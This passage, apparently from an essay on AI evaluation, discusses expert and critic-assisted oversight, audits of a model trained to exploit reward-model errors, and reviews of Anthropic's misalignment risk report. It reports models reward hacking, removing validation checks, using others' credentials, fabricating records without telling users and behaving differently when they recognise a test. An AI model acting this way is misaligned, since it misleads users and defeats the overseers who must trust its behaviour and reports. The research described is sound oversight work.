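More deliberation doesn't always improve a rater's verdict, though. Spending an extra hour on the policy's own arguments may leave the rater further from the truth, while an hour with the source text should help. And raters may still disagree about some questions, such as when a customer-service bot should offer a refund, however long they reflect.

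### Experts, critics and later outcomes

Giving evaluators more time isn't enough to make their judgements reliable. *Open Problems* cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Expertise matters more when a task is hard. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields spent over half an hour per question on average, with free use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the right field got 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

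Experts avoid many of the errors laypeople make, but not all of them. The remaining disagreement may come from the experts or from faulty questions. Experts who learned from the same textbooks can also share a mistake. They also share tastes, which matters if they judge style as well as facts.

Researchers can use gaps like the one between 34% and 65% to test supervision. They have non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, then have experts check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early version of this test. People who could question an unreliable chatbot answered substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did alone.

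It is important to compare the assisted non-experts with the model alone. If non-experts rise from 34% to 50% with a model's help, they have closed about half the gap to the experts, but if the model would have scored 60% alone, their supervision made its answers worse. This kind of test also needs experts who know more than the model. Leading models have since outscored the experts on a hard subset of the GPQA questions, and on such tasks the experts' answers no longer provide a clear standard.

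Another approach gives raters a critic, a model that points out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained one at OpenAI to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

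The 63% is a preference rate, so it has the same weakness as any other win rate. The number of bugs caught is better evidence. The critic also learned partly from human preferences between critiques, so it could have learned to write criticism that sounds perceptive, as a policy learns to write answers that sound right.

Debate gives each adviser a reason to point out the other's errors, and in the study of COVID-19 claims it helped people where a single adviser didn't. But if both advisers are copies of one model, neither can point out a fact the model doesn't know. The person judging may also prefer the better speaker.

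Evaluation by later outcomes depends least on anyone's judgement of the answer. In the simulated shop, later outcomes distinguished two assistants that customers had at first rated almost equally. This evaluation can still share the training signal's errors when the outcome never reveals them. A buyer quickly finds out that a vacuum cleaner lacks the right filter, but someone who reads a false claim that the council approved a bridge may never learn that it was false.

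Combining these methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. According to *Open Problems*, such combinations may be hard to find because many of the problems with RLHF also affect the alternatives.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

None of these methods measures how often an evaluator misses a fault that nobody knows about. Researchers can test this by creating a fault themselves. They train a model to pursue a hidden objective, then ask people who don't know the objective to investigate the model. The idea is the same as hiding the score of an Atari game, but this experiment tests the evaluators instead of the policy.

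In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, errors included. They first taught the model about a list of supposed reward-model errors, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that training had never rewarded.

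Four teams then looked for anything worrying, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three found the objective by searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysing the model's internal activations. The fourth team failed, with only the access an ordinary customer has and neither the training data nor the model's internals.

This result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. The successful teams also knew they were in an exercise and had reason to expect something to find. A planted objective may be easier to detect than an accidental one, because deliberate training may leave clearer traces in the data. If auditors and the people who plant objectives think of the same kinds of fault, the exercise will make the auditors look better than they are.

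AI companies now use models as auditors too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that change a task or its surroundings, watch how another model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that got in the way, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests that it can run on every new model. An auditor agent can look for faults too rare to appear in ordinary use, but if it had the same training as the model it audits, it may share some of that model's blind spots.

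A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so the test scores overstated how often these models would misbehave. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they would misbehave.

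A test's usefulness depends on keeping it separate from training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report. It adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

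In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic combines evidence of this kind to argue that its Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is present across situations and unknown to the company is "very unlikely".

Four arguments support that claim, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and Anthropic's tests of their alignment. According to the report's headings, each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how well the arguments combine.

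Combining evaluators works badly if they share a weakness, as a test suite and a code reviewer can. One possible shared weakness is that the model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is not an independent judge of itself.

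METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

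This is a fairly severe judgement of the evidence, despite the agreement about the risk. Confidence that rests on models' limited capabilities weakens as models improve, in a way that good evidence of alignment would not. This confidence also assumes that the models aren't hiding what they can do, which Anthropic names as another limitation.

The reviewers weren't fully independent either. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change during its checks. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Reviewers who rely on Anthropic's report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't easily find a fault that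 Anthropic overlooked.

METR had more evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the model, early results from its own unreleased tests, and material from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test could pass it without being safe.
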